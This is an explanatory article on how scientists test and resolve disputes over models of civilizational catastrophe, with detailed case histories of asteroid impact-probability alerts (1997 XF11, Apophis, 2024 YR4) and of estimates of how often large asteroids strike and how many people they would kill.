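# How scientific communities settle disputes between rival models of civilizational catastrophe

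## How a catastrophe that has never happened can be modelled and tested

A civilizational catastrophe is an event that would kill a large share of humanity or wreck the institutions most people depend on. The usual candidates are a large asteroid impact, abrupt climate change, the cold and famine that might follow a nuclear war and, more recently, a disaster caused by artificial intelligence. No civilization has lived through any of these at full scale. Most of what researchers know about them comes from catastrophe models, which are chains of calculations that lead from a cause, such as a war or an impact, to large-scale harm. Specialists disagree about these models, and their estimates sometimes differ by enormous factors. Governments have to decide what to do in the meantime.

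Most forecasts can be tested by repetition. If a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, anyone can check whether about 30 of them were wet. Predictions of apocalypse cannot be tested this way. The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that experiment cannot verify them, "at least not more than once". Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) quote this remark in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a review of 67 published estimates.

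Historical records can make rare disasters look less likely than they are. A disaster with a 0.4% chance of happening each year has about a two in three chance of not appearing in a century of records, and a researcher who relied on such records would underestimate the risk. Records also can't include a disaster that would have killed the people keeping them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* starts from the fact that the worst catastrophes have no past cases to count. Scientists therefore test the parts of a model against events that do happen, compare the model with others, or ask experts.

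### The causal chain and two kinds of doubt

The causal chain of a catastrophe model is its ordered series of steps, each of which someone can question and sometimes test separately. For example, a homeowner may wonder whether tonight's storm will flood her cellar. In her model, rain falls on the roof, the gutters carry it to a drain, the drain overflows, and water runs down the cellar steps. She can test one step without a flood by emptying a bucket of water into the drain this afternoon and timing how fast it drains.

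She may still be unsure how much rain will fall, or how many litres a minute the drain can take. This is parameter uncertainty, doubt about the numbers fed into a model whose structure she accepts. But the water might come up through the floor, because a wet month has raised the groundwater. Her calculation leaves out groundwater, and measuring the drain more accurately won't fix that. Doubt about whether a model contains the right processes is structural uncertainty. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*, make the same distinction for climate models, where the question of the best parameter values arises only once the modeller has chosen a structure.

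Errors in a model's inputs or in its structure can ruin an estimate. Beard and colleagues describe two analyses of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses starts a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts a structural error in the predictions for Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The designers expected a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

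### Confirmation and verification

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that passing every test its builders can think of does not verify a model, in the sense of showing it to be true. Natural systems are open, so an influence that the model omits can always affect the outcome. They give the example of a woman who promises, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds that she is not at home because her mother has died. She made the promise honestly, but it did not cover every circumstance that could call her away.

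A model that matches the data may still be wrong. Suppose a researcher plans to stay home and work on a paper if it rains. A visitor finds her at home working and concludes that it is raining, but the sun is out and she stayed in because she thought the paper important. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent, and a modeller makes it by treating a match with data as proof. Several different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel each other.

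A successful test provides confirmation, which is a matter of degree and grows with the number and variety of observations that agree with the model. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but often not which assumption is wrong. This is a good practical reason to test a causal chain one step at a time, because fewer assumptions could then be responsible for a failure.

Taken strictly, the argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, so it gives no more reason to distrust models of nuclear winter than to distrust tide tables. Their evidence from groundwater modelling is more worrying. Modellers tune these models until they reproduce past measurements. When researchers later checked five of them, none had predicted the future accurately, either because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed. A catastrophe model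 has to extrapolate much further beyond its data. In *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2009) argues that a good fit with past data can support only the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. On that view, a climate model's success in reproducing the past century's warming is some reason to trust it on gradual warming, but rather less reason to trust it on whether an ocean current will collapse.

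### The tools

The most direct tool is monitoring, which means measuring the hazard repeatedly, as astronomers do when they track an asteroid. Monitoring can settle a dispute if the hazard already exists and the decisive change appears in time. It cannot measure the effects of a war that nobody has fought, and researchers may be unable to tell a trend from natural variation in a short record. Beard and colleagues mention that researchers can extend a sparse record by counting near misses as well as disasters.

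A natural analogue is a real event that resembles one step of the modelled catastrophe, such as a wildfire plume or an ancient warm period. Disputes over analogues are nearly always about how close the resemblance is. A standard example is the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Modellers fed data on the eruption into climate models, and the models correctly predicted the climate's response, according to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research. This result is good evidence of how the climate reacts to particles high in the atmosphere, but it is no evidence of how much smoke a burning city would send up there.

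In a model intercomparison, several groups run different models on the same inputs to find where and why the results differ. Fixing the inputs separates disagreements about starting assumptions from disagreements about physics. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models that inherit the same mistake will agree on it. *Uncertainty*, a guide from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, lists two reasons for caution: the models may not be fully independent of each other, and the usual intercomparisons may not cover the whole range of structural uncertainty.

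Observational constraints are statistical methods that use measurements to narrow or reweight the projections of a set of models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relied on them in 2021, after some of the newest climate models had projected implausibly fast warming. Researchers checked which models reproduced the warming of recent decades and gave less weight to those that did so poorly. The method cannot supply a process that all the models lack. Structural faults within a single model also limit how far observations can constrain it. A poster on the site of US CLIVAR, an American climate research programme, describes a large set of variants of one global climate model that researchers used to work out the extent of this limit.

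Where measurements are lacking, researchers use expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine specialists' probability estimates. In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Another method gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. As Beard and colleagues point out, nobody can check an expert's record on events without precedent, and skill at short-range forecasts may not transfer to them. Elicitation shows what specialists believe and how much they disagree. One study of sea-level rise found them "exceedingly uncertain" about the key question, a useful finding that adds no evidence about the ice itself.

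An assessment panel is a committee that reviews research for a government or an international body and draws conclusions from it. The IPCC has its authors report the probability of a finding separately from their confidence in the evidence, a practice Beard and colleagues recommend to others. A panel can tell outsiders which claims most of a field accepts. It can also identify missing measurements, though it seldom makes them itself. Its conclusions depend heavily on who its members are and what the sponsor asked.

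Adversarial collaboration is a study designed jointly by people who disagree, to find out what would change their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the practice, had modest hopes for it. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalls experiments he ran with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. Each would agree in advance that a certain result would contradict their own theory. When that result came in, the loser found a reason, often within minutes, why it did not. Kahneman still thought the method worthwhile, because each side pushes for experiments that the other would never have picked. Opponents in a dispute over a catastrophe can use this method to test a step they choose together, though they cannot run the whole disaster.

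### The chance that the argument is wrong

All of these tools leave some doubt behind, and when the calculated probability is very small the leftover doubt can outweigh the calculation. Ord and colleagues express this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the risk argument is sound: its theory and model are adequate and its arithmetic is correct. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

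where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. A safety study supplies only P(X|A). The public wants to know P(X).

Suppose a study puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, and one in a thousand studies of its quality has a serious flaw. Then P(A) is 0.999 and P(not A) is 0.001. For illustration, Ord and colleagues set the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed at one in a thousand as well. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term.

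There is some evidence for the flaw rate. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Retraction is a crude proxy, since it also includes fraud and misses many honest errors. A closer case is an influential study of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, which put the risk of producing a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year of operation. The study's argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, one physicist spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that when an estimate is this low, the disaster is much less likely than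 an error in the estimate.

The safety case for the New York collider had a flaw of this kind. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions with cosmic rays. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find themselves on a planet that survived, however dangerous the collisions are. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at under one in a trillion a year. As far as anyone can tell, the safety case reached the right conclusion despite its unsound argument.

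The main objection is that P(X|not A) is itself hard to estimate, and the total is almost proportional to it. If it is one in ten, the total in the worked example rises to about one in ten thousand. If it is one in a million, the total is about two in a billion, only double the study's figure. Ord and colleagues concede that this is the hardest term to estimate and that people have very little idea what value to give it. Their defence is to run the formula backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Geneva collider, with 6.5 billion lives at stake and a flaw rate of one in ten thousand, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Anyone who wants to switch the machine on should have to justify that number. The philosopher Huw Price makes the related point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that imprecise and contested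 probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. The defence works against false precision, but it does not justify announcing one in a million instead, because that figure also rests on a guess.

Allowing for the chance that a risk argument is flawed matters only for extreme estimates, and barely changes an estimate of 10%. A second, independent argument makes the conclusion more reliable, because both would have to fail. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. Any black holes it made should evaporate. If they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

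### How disputes end

Some disputes over catastrophe models end when one side is shown wrong, usually by a measurement. Others narrow from the whole catastrophe to a specific step, such as how high the smoke rises. Others persist, with each side keeping its model and its estimate.

The best evidence on how often opponents give way comes from the social sciences. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. None thought the results favoured the other side more. The most common outcome was a better understanding of when each side was right, which is close to narrowing the dispute to a specific step. These scholars had all finished a joint project, so the figures probably overstate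 how well the method works. Physical measurements can be harder to explain away than psychological ones, but it would still be rash to wait for the losers to concede. A better sign that a dispute is over is that other specialists no longer treat the question as open.

Eight disputes follow, ordered roughly from the one that observation settles most directly to the one it settles least. Astronomers can refine the odds that a particular asteroid will hit Earth by continuing to watch it. Counting can establish how often large asteroids strike, but the number of deaths has to come from a model. Ships can sample the water above the Arctic seabed for methane today, but not in the warmer climate of a future century. Antarctic ice cliffs and the Atlantic overturning circulation are harder because each may have a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks move it to a different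 state, and observers might recognise it only afterwards. Nuclear winter would follow a war, so the early dispute relied on evidence from events such as oil fires. The later dispute, over regional war, depends on soot from burning cities, and nobody will burn a city as an experiment. Official reviews of nuclear winter are eighth because a committee has to reach a judgement even where observations are lacking. AI follows these eight because experts still disagree about what the steps to catastrophe are.

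## The odds that a particular asteroid will hit Earth

When astronomers discover an asteroid near Earth, they have only a few nights of measurements, so they cannot say exactly where it will be in several years. If some of its possible paths meet the Earth, they publish a probability of impact. Within two months, this probability for the asteroid 2024 YR4 rose from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 32 and then fell to practically zero. Separate groups calculated it without any serious dispute, although a similar scare in 1998 had caused a bitter one.

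### How an impact probability is calculated

Astronomers photograph the asteroid against stars whose positions they know and measure where it was at each moment. Every measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data about equally well. A computer finds the orbit that fits best and the range of others that the errors allow. It then projects these orbits forward to the date when the asteroid comes near the Earth, accounting for the gravity of the Sun and planets. The impact probability is the share of these orbits that hit the Earth, with more weight on those that fit the data better. If 100 of 10,000 equally plausible orbits hit, the probability is 1%.

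Specialists call an asteroid's possible orbits virtual asteroids. Milani and Valsecchi (2015), in *Whom should we call?*, explain that specialists need a swarm of them because Earth-crossing asteroids move chaotically, so uncertainty about an orbit grows exponentially with time. A close pass by Earth greatly increases that uncertainty. Near Earth there may also be a "keyhole", a small region where the planet's gravity would bend a passing asteroid onto a path that hits Earth in a later year.

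By the date of the encounter, the virtual asteroids have usually spread out into a long, thin line, because astronomers tend to know the shape of an orbit better than the asteroid's position along it. Similarly, a passenger may know a bus route but not how late the bus is running. Timing matters because the Earth moves by its own width in about seven minutes.

### Why the odds often rise before they fall

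Suppose an asteroid's possible positions form a line 1.3 million km long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth covers 13,000 km of it. The probability of impact is 13,000 divided by 1,300,000, or 1%. If new observations cut the line to 650,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the probability doubles to 2%, because the Earth covers the same 13,000 km of a shorter line. Another cut, to 325,000 km, raises it to 4% if the line still includes the Earth. If the next cut leaves a stretch of about 160,000 km that does not include the Earth, the probability drops to zero.

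A rise in the odds from 1% to 2% is no reason to expect another rise. Each time the line of the asteroid's possible positions halves, the Earth has roughly an even chance of falling off it, so the odds become either 2% or zero, which average out to the original 1%. The asteroids that make the news are mostly those for which the Earth stayed on the line through several halvings. An asteroid that was going to hit would look the same at first, but its odds would keep climbing to 100%.

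In practice, positions near the middle of the line are more likely than those at the ends, so the odds change less regularly. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) still describes the typical pattern as an early rise followed by a fall to zero or nearly zero.

### The 1997 XF11 affair

In December 1997 the astronomer Jim Scotti discovered 1997 XF11, an asteroid one or two kilometres across, large enough that an impact could threaten civilization. On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, director of the Minor Planet Center, the world's clearing house for asteroid measurements, announced that it would pass about 46,000 km from the Earth in October 2028. He wrote that it was "virtually certain" to come closer than the Moon and, in a note for the press, that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". Chapman (1999) gives a detailed but not neutral history of the affair in *The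 Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*; he was among Marsden's sharpest critics. According to Chapman, Marsden had not checked the result with any outside scientist. At least one colleague worked out from the announcement that the odds of a collision must be around one in a thousand, and the story made headlines around the world.

Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), asked Marsden for his latest measurements, which he normally held back for a month. That evening they concluded that the chance of an impact in 2028 was zero. The region of the asteroid's possible positions was more than a thousand times longer than it was wide, and it passed to one side of the Earth. Marsden stood by his statement until the next day, when Eleanor Helin of JPL and her colleagues found the asteroid in photographs from 1990. With eight years of data instead of three months, both groups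 calculated that it would miss by nearly a million kilometres.

JPL's press release of that day, *Asteroid will miss Earth by comfortable distance in 2028*, reported that Yeomans and Chodas had ruled out an impact before anyone found the old photographs. The photographs established the miss distance, though many people remember them as what ended the danger. Chapman goes further and argues that measurements from December 1997 would have been enough to rule out an impact. Nobody had done the calculation, partly for lack of funding.

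*Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)*, another account of the affair, reports that before the photographs turned up, every team except Yeomans's thought the chance of a collision was small but not zero. This is at least partly right, because the Finnish astronomer Karri Muinonen at first put the maximum probability at between 4 and 20 in a million. His later analysis lowered it to below 10⁻⁴². Marsden also came to accept that a collision in 2028 would have required something highly unusual, such as an earlier encounter with another asteroid.

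Marsden did not accept that he had been wrong to raise the alarm. In *1997 XF11*, Marsden (1999) calculated that the asteroid could have passed the Earth in 2028 and come back to hit it in 2037 or 2040, with odds of up to about 1 in 100,000. Chodas agreed with the rough size of this figure. Chapman replied that an undiscovered asteroid of the same size has about the same chance of hitting the Earth in any single year, so there had been no need to hurry. Marsden was right that the data of March 1998 left some risk, but the risk was for other years and a hundred times smaller than the public had been led to think, and he calculated it only afterwards. His stronger argument was that Helin's team looked for the photographs because he had asked for old images. In *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*, Chapman (1998) answers that Marsden could have asked for them by telephone.

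Chapman also criticizes the JPL pair for announcing "zero" within hours. He considers it irresponsible for a researcher to insist on odds below about one in a billion. The pair's computed probability was below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, too small for the computer to represent. A plotting error had also rotated their picture of the uncertainty region by 90 degrees. The error did not change the result, but it shows why Ord and colleagues distrust very small calculated risks.

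### From a review committee to independent systems

In June 1999 a meeting in Turin endorsed the Torino scale, which the astronomer Richard Binzel had devised for telling the public about possible impacts. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) also set up a voluntary, confidential review. Under its *Position Statement* (2001), anyone who predicted a possible impact could send the data and calculations to a small team of specialists, who would normally reply within 72 hours. The IAU encouraged this review for any object that posed at least as much risk as the background risk from all other asteroids.

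Confidentiality also caused trouble. In 1999 the mathematician Andrea Milani sent colleagues a paper that gave another asteroid, 1999 AN10, a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth, and then quietly posted it on his website. The moderator of an internet forum found it and accused him of a cover-up. In a discussion printed with Engvold (2007), *The IAU Role*, the astronomer Alan Harris says the review committee backfired because it worked more or less in secret.

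A second computer system soon made the committee largely unnecessary. From 2002 one system in Pisa and another at JPL, called Sentry, scanned the same public data for possible impacts. The two teams compared their results in serious cases and posted them as soon as they agreed. Milani says in the same discussion that duplication solved the verification problem and took a lot of stress off the team that had worked alone. Outsiders could download the Pisa software and repeat the calculation.

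The asteroid Apophis, more than 300 metres across, tested this arrangement in December 2004. The early measurements were so poor that the teams spent three days checking them before releasing anything. The probability of an impact on 13 April 2029 started at 0.02% and peaked at 2.7%, or 1 in 37, according to *NEOviz* (2024), a paper on displaying asteroid orbits. The press barely noticed because the Indian Ocean tsunami struck within the same few days. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) write in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that the alert ended when astronomers found Apophis in Spacewatch telescope images taken three months before its discovery. Radar measurements later ruled out the smaller remaining risks of an impact in other years.

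### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Three systems soon estimated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit on 22 December 2032: Sentry at JPL, Aegis at the European Space Agency (ESA), and NEODyS, the Italian service that grew out of the Pisa work. Borzych (2025) reviewed the episode for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, after interviewing 36 specialists and reading some 900 emails. He reports that the first three estimates were within 20% of one another. The two European estimates were just high enough for level 1 on the Torino scale, but JPL's was not. Asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year, and most soon drop back to level 0.

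In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia of JPL simulated the observations still to come and found a 70% chance that the asteroid's impact probability would pass 1%. Above 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, has to issue a warning for any object larger than 10 metres. An object of this size would also reach level 3 on the Torino scale. On 21 January, the estimates were 0.5% from JPL, 0.99% from ESA and 0.89% from NEODyS.

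The three groups met on each of the next two days. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, reports that they compared how much weight each gave to particular measurements, which ones it threw out, and how it allowed for timing errors. They kept their separate methods. They accepted minor differences but decided that all three estimates should cross 1% at the same time, which they did on 27 January. Because the groups had coordinated this, the shared date is weak evidence that their calculations agreed independently. The earlier figures, which differed by a factor of two, are better evidence of how closely the calculations agreed.

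IAWN issued its notification on 29 January, its first outside an exercise. By then the asteroid was fading as it moved away, and only larger telescopes could still measure it. Moonlight stopped observations for about a week in February. After they resumed, the probability peaked on 18 February at 3.1% according to JPL, 2.8% according to ESA and 2.3% according to NEODyS. A day later, new measurements from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's figure (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025). JPL's fell to 1.5% that day and to 0.28% the day after. By 25 February, JPL put the probability at 0.004% and ESA put it at 0.001%.

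The measurements that ruled out a significant threat to Earth also shifted the asteroid's likely positions towards the Moon. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* put the chance of a lunar impact at 1.7%, and the estimate rose to about 4% before the asteroid faded from view in May 2025. Astronomers generally expected to wait until 2028 to see it again, but the James Webb Space Telescope detected it in February 2026, when it was reflecting about as much light as an almond at the distance of the Moon (NASA, 2026).

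De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give the figures along a single line, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Before the Webb observations, the best estimate put the asteroid 269,000 km from the Earth along this line, with a standard error of 23,000 km. The Moon covered the stretch from 257,870 to 260,500 km. About 4% of a bell curve with that mean and standard error lies within this stretch, so the probability of a lunar impact was about 4%. The new estimate was 280,610 km, with a standard error of 720 km. This is about 28 standard errors from the near edge of the Moon, so the probability is effectively zero. NASA and ESA announced the result in March 2026. De Wit and colleagues also ruled out any impact with the Earth in the next hundred years.

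### Why the groups agree

The groups work from the same public measurements, so none of them can have information the others lack, as Marsden did for a few hours in 1998. They also accept the same physics. Almost all the doubt is parameter uncertainty, about exactly where the asteroid is and how fast it is moving. The main process that a gravity-only model leaves out is a slight push from the heat an asteroid gives off. De Wit and colleagues found that for 2024 YR4 this push would widen the uncertainty by only about 5%.

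Independent software protects against programming mistakes, and comparing results before publication catches many of the rest, but neither would reveal an error in something the groups share. A report of the IAU's *Working Group on Near Earth Objects* notes that most of the code in Pisa and at JPL was independent but that both systems relied on the same theories of motion. The best evidence for those theories is that they keep predicting asteroids' positions correctly. When Webb detected 2024 YR4 after nine months without a measurement, the asteroid was half a standard error from its predicted position.

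Finally, astronomers usually get the answer within weeks, before anyone has spent much time defending a number, though this depends partly on luck. On 4 February 2025 Farnocchia's simulations showed that the probability would most likely drop below 0.1%, but in the worst case it could pass 20%, and the asteroid might have faded from view while the risk was still substantial. Even if astronomers had agreed on the odds, governments would then have had to decide whether to build a deflection mission before the next good observations in 2028. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*, Kathryn Kumamoto, who heads planetary defence at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said that waiting those years was not an option.

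### What the official review found lacking

Borzych judges the response a success, which is unsurprising in a review that NASA ordered of its own work, but he lists many faults. The worst was that alerts reached some people too late. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance very precisely while it is close, and this one was close enough for the Goldstone radar in California until about 29 December. To use it, someone would have had to phone its three operators, who were away for the holidays, before anybody knew that the asteroid mattered. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could have determined the orbit by 2 January about as well as ordinary telescopes and Webb did by May. Astronomers who study what asteroids are made of also missed the best days for observing the asteroid, because they don't routinely watch the risk lists.

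Some of the data were poor. About a fifth of the measurements came in an old format that could not include error estimates, so analysts gave them less weight or left them out, even though some were probably good. Other measurements relied on outdated star catalogues. The Minor Planet Center had trouble replacing faulty measurements quickly and does not have enough staff to work around the clock.

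Very few people can do orbit calculations at this level. When wildfires forced most of JPL's analysts to evacuate in January, Farnocchia kept the work going from his home in Idaho. Demand for this work will probably grow, because the new Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's planned NEO Surveyor space telescope should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys do. The experts Borzych consulted expect the two telescopes to add between several level 1 alerts a year and one a month.

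## How often large asteroids hit and how many people they would kill

Astronomers can calculate orbits only for asteroids they have found, and at the end of 1992 they had found fewer than a tenth of the near-Earth asteroids one kilometre across. Most of the danger came from objects nobody was tracking, so anyone estimating it had to work from averages. Clark Chapman, later Marsden's critic in the 1997 XF11 affair, and David Morrison of NASA published the best-known estimate in Nature in 1994. Ball, in *Beware bolts from the blue*, told newspaper readers that, by this estimate, an impact was as likely to kill them as an aeroplane crash.

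### One in 20,000

The estimate multiplies three numbers:

lifetime risk = impacts per year × share of humanity killed × years in a lifetime

Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, a companion chapter to the Nature paper, give the figures. An asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe hits about once every 500,000 years, and kills 1.5 billion people. About 5.5 billion were alive at the time. For a lifetime of 70 years, the product is

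1/500,000 × 1.5/5.5 × 70 ≈ 1/26,000

Tsunamis from somewhat smaller impacts in the ocean might add a few hundred deaths a year to the average of 3,000, which brings the risk to roughly 1 in 20,000. No actual year is like this average, because impacts kill nobody in nearly all years, and once in half a million years one kills more than a billion people.

The estimated frequency of large impacts came from counting craters on the Moon's dark plains, which record about three billion years of impacts. Morrison and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and assumed a death toll just above that. They chose a threshold of 500,000 megatons of TNT for such an impact, the energy of a stony asteroid a little over 1.5 km across, and warned that the true threshold could be ten times lower or higher. The lifetime risk could therefore be anywhere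 from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

This range was much narrower than one given at a NASA workshop in 1981, where some participants put the chance that an impact would destroy civilization at about 1 in 100,000 a year. Chapman and Morrison report in *Risk to Civilization* that these participants thought it could be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million.

### Counting the asteroids

Astronomers could test estimates of how often large asteroids hit by searching for the asteroids. In 1998 the US Congress told NASA to search for those larger than one kilometre, with the aim of finding 90% of them within ten years. Astronomers knew of about 200 when this search, the Spaceguard Survey, began, which was some 20% of the total according to Astronomy (2025).

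Astronomers can estimate what percentage of large asteroids they have found without knowing the total, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches 50, and 40 of them have a mark. About 80% of the fish in the pond are probably marked, so there are about 125 in all. Similarly, if 95 of every 100 large asteroids that a telescope picks up are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 95% complete. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) cites the astronomers Harris and D'Abramo for this use of re-detections.

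The method can make the catalogue look more complete than it is if some asteroids are much harder to detect than others. An asteroid whose orbital period nearly matches the Earth's, for example, can stay out of view for many years. Astronomers correct for this by simulating a population of asteroids and working out which ones a real survey would have missed.

Estimates of the number of large near-Earth asteroids agree well. The US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gives a total of about 940 larger than one kilometre, of which astronomers had found nearly 85%. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) estimated 981, give or take 19, based on 428 near-Earth asteroids detected by a space telescope that measures heat instead of visible light. It concluded that the search for these large asteroids had met its goal of finding 90% of them. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids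 as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 found and about 50 still to find, which makes the catalogue about 95% complete.

Astronomers estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by multiplying the number of them by the average chance that one hits in a given year. The National Research Council used a chance of 1.6 in a billion, which gives one impact about every 660,000 years for 940 asteroids. The 2016 population study has an average of about 4 in a billion, which would give one every 270,000 years. The frequency is therefore still uncertain by a factor of two or three, even though astronomers know almost exactly how many of these asteroids there are.

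Astronomers know where most large asteroids are going, and none of those found by 2010 had a significant chance of hitting the Earth within a century. Space.com's *Earth is safe from a devastating asteroid impact for 1,000 years (probably)* describes a later study that extended the search for dangerous encounters to a thousand years. When astronomers rule out a collision, they can stop counting that asteroid toward expected deaths, which leaves the residual risk from undiscovered objects. The National Research Council credits the asteroid survey with reducing expected deaths from more than 1,000 a year to 91, though the lower figure also reflects smaller estimates of tsunami deaths and of the number of mid-sized asteroids. Alan Harris put the lifetime risk of dying from an impact at about 1 in 700,000, according to Slate (2008).

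The asteroids would have missed Earth whether or not anyone had surveyed them. The committee compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing a street, which does not change the traffic.

About half of the estimated 91 deaths a year came from undiscovered asteroids above one kilometre, when 15% of asteroids that size had not been found. With only 5% not yet found, the total should be around 60 a year on the same assumptions, and lower after allowing for the smaller asteroids found since.

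The catalogue of those smaller asteroids is much less complete. By August 2025 NASA had counted 11,373 larger than 140 metres, with about 14,000 left to find. The Washington Times (2026) reported that NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said in February 2026 that the agency had located about 40% of them. In 2011 the NEOWISE team estimated the total at 13,200, give or take 1,900, which is about half of NASA's current estimate. Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, expects the catalogue to be about 76% complete after NASA's planned NEO Surveyor telescope has worked for five years. The number of known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes has risen from just over 2,500 when Chapman (2004) wrote *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* to 43,227 in ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026).

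An asteroid of 140 metres would devastate a region, but most would fall in the sea or on empty land. One hits about every 30,000 years, so the chance that one hits during a given person's life is around 1 in 400, and the chance that it kills that person is far smaller. Comparisons of impacts with other dangers can easily confuse these two chances. According to ScienceAlert, Nugent and colleagues updated Chapman and Morrison's comparison and calculated the chance that each event occurs during an average life of 71 years.

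Comets are a bigger gap, because no survey can catalogue all the long-period ones. These take more than 200 years to go round the Sun, and astronomers would have at most a few years' warning of one's arrival. Before the Spaceguard Survey, they made up less than about 1% of the risk, but 1% of 1,000 deaths a year is 10, which is no longer negligible next to 91. Napier (2015) argues that the number of dangerous objects also varies over time, because giant comets sometimes arrive from among the outer planets. On that view, counting today's asteroids underestimates the risk over the next 10,000 years. More complete asteroid surveys cannot resolve this objection, because it is about a different population.

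### The dispute over asteroid sizes

Astronomers who estimate an asteroid's size from its brightness in visible light have to assume how much light its surface reflects, because a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. Infrared telescopes measure an asteroid's heat, which gives a better estimate of its size. The NEOWISE team used infrared measurements from NASA's WISE space telescope to estimate the diameters of about 150,000 asteroids. Errors in diameter matter because an asteroid 20% wider than expected has about 70% more mass and hits with about 70% more energy.

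Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, challenged these diameters in 2016. His first objection was that the team's model treated reflected sunlight and emitted heat inconsistently. By Kirchhoff's law, a surface that reflects well at some wavelength emits little heat at that wavelength. Earlier researchers could ignore the law because they mostly worked at long wavelengths, where reflected sunlight is negligible, but some of the WISE measurements contain a lot of reflected sunlight.

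His other main objection was about the published tables. The best way to check an asteroid's diameter is to compare it with one from radar, a spacecraft, or an occultation, in which observers time how long the asteroid blocks a star. In *Asteroid thermal modeling in the presence of reflected sunlight* (2016), Myhrvold calls this the only way to judge the accuracy of the NEOWISE diameters. But he found that some diameters in the team's tables exactly matched these measurements. He later counted 117 asteroids for which the team had copied such values and labelled them as results of its own model. Anyone who used these entries to test the model would be comparing the measurements with themselves.

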